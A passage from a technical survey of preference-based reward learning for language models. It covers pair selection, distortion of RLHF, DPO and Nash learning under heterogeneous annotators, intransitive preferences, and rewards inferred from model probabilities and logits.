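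In simulations where the theory's assumptions hold, the design based on the reference model did nearly as well as the ideal one. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and drawing answers according to the reference model did poorly. Han and colleagues then tested the method on language models, where the matrices are only approximations based on the models' internal features:

- **Film reviews.** With GPT-2 Large, they selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts, or one of the 28 possible pairs among eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Over 30 and 80 repetitions respectively, the selected pairs gave more positive reviews for the same KL divergence than arbitrary pairs did.
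- **Helpful and harmless dialogue.** With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons from a pool of 160,800. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures, and the selected data gave a higher win rate each time.

These language-model tests compared the criterion only with taking the first pairs in the list, so they don't show whether it beats other ways of selecting informative pairs.

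### Distortion in the social-choice sense

The methods above assume that one reward describes all the annotators. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead let each person have their own reward, called a utility, and ask how useful the trained model is to people on average. They use the term "distortion", from voting theory, for the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations.

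Gölz and colleagues' distortion measures lost welfare, and it can be large even with unlimited comparisons. The geometric distortion of the softmax map instead concerns a single chooser and compares how strongly policies respond to reward changes in different places.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by softmax at β = 10. A minority of 31.6% values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks A over another answer 99.995% of the time, and the majority picks it 26.9% of the time, so overall A is picked half the time. The other answers also tie with each other, so every pair is split evenly. Yet A has an average utility of 0.316, while each other answer has 0.068. If each person gives only one comparison, nobody can tell from the data that A has the highest average utility.

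The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only 2.2 times as far from one half. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, which is also the cause of the geometric distortion. As the majority's utility shrinks towards zero and the minority's share adjusts to keep the ties, the loss in this example approaches

(β/2) / tanh(β/2),

which is 5.0 at β = 10. The formula is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. The geometric distortion for two actions with the same range of rewards is about 5,500, because it divides the steepest slope by the flattest one. Flat regions therefore make a person's reward much harder to recover than an answer with reasonable average utility.

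Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many answers and each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than this formula gives. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the KL limit allows. The proof bounds the logistic curve above and below with straight lines, which turns win rates into bounds on average utility.

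RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most of order β². With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. The construction uses three answers at β = 10:

| Group | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

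Almost all comparisons involve C. B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.0245% of the time against 0.0223%), because the tiny minority's firm choices outweigh the majority's mild preference for A. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A, although A's average utility is 500 times B's. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit rules C out, and RLHF trains the model to choose B over A.

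This requires the labelled pairs to have a very different distribution from the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. On-policy sampling would avoid this mismatch, but it wouldn't resolve the ties in the earlier example.

Disagreement can also make it impossible for any single reward to fit the data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which annotators pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The three log odds sum to 3 log 2, but the reward gaps that would have to match them must sum to zero around the cycle. The best single reward gives all three answers the same value, and its average log loss on each comparison is 0.057 nats higher than that of the true probabilities.

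Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model's features can't distinguish answers that people treat differently. The agreement cost arises when no single reward fits the preferences the features do distinguish. The same split applies to DPO. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But with unlimited data and perfect training, adding features can't make the best reward fit worse, because it can ignore them. Any rise in total loss must therefore come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or a restriction on the rewards.

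### When the model's probabilities are visible

Someone with access to a language model's output probabilities can compute the probability of a given answer by feeding the model that answer and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. If they could only count samples, they would need about a billion to expect to see an answer that the model writes once in a billion attempts. Taking the logarithm of the computed probability then removes the compression, as it does for Aitchison distance.

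For a model trained with a KL penalty, the observer also needs the reference model's probabilities and τ. If the model has reached the optimum, the implicit reward formula then gives the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt. These gaps match the reward used in training, including the reward model's errors. If training stopped early, the formula gives the gaps for a reward that would make the current policy optimal, which may differ from the reward used in training.

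Kim and colleagues study a related case, in which a program uses a reward model's scores directly instead of sampling noisy choices from them. The learning error then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but only down to a floor set by the reward model's own error. Even without label noise, one such method had a slightly lower length-adjusted win rate than on-policy DPO after three rounds of their chat experiment (44.0% versus 45.4%).

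Sequential rewards also remain ambiguous even when the probabilities are visible. A language model chooses one token at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the soft Bellman equations to a model fine-tuned on example answers. With no discounting and β = 1, the long-run values V again cancel over a complete answer, except at the prompt, so the total reward is the answer's log probability plus V(prompt). The individual token rewards are not unique. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, their log probabilities are −0.69 and −2.30. Used as rewards, these can be changed by potential shaping to 4.31 and −7.30, adding 5 to the first and subtracting 5 from the second, without changing the total or the policy.

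Some researchers derive a reward from the model's logits, the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Li and colleagues that the logits are the long-run values Q for an inverse reinforcement learning problem. Subtracting the next state's V from the logit gives what they call the endogenous reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same construction and concludes that training on text builds a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data.

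The construction doesn't establish that conclusion, because every policy with positive probabilities is the softmax policy of some reward. A model trained on inconsistent text would have an endogenous reward too. The token rewards also depend on an arbitrary choice. Adding a constant c(text) to all the logits in one state leaves the token probabilities unchanged but changes the endogenous reward by c(text) − c(text with the token added), which is another case of shaping. Whatever the constant, complete answers to the same prompt are ranked by their probability.

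Ranking answers by probability usually favours short ones, since each extra token lowers the total. *Beyond Imitation* gives length bias as one reason for using shaping to remove V from the token rewards. The ranking also reproduces any errors in the training text, which matters because Li and colleagues' proof assumes that this text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations. If a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer 0.3, the misconception's reward is higher by log 2. Knowing the probabilities exactly doesn't correct this, because the assumption linking them to quality is wrong. A test of an extracted reward therefore has to compare it with judgements collected separately. The reward reproduces the model's own token probabilities by construction, so a match with them is not evidence that the reward is right.

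Implicit rewards can also generalise poorly to new wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer affects the implicit reward of another, using a coefficient for each pair of tokens. If the model gave both tokens low probabilities, the coefficient is close to 1 when they are the same and close to 0 when they differ. Training on an answer may therefore do little to raise the implicit reward of a paraphrase that shares few words with it, even though people would judge the two alike.
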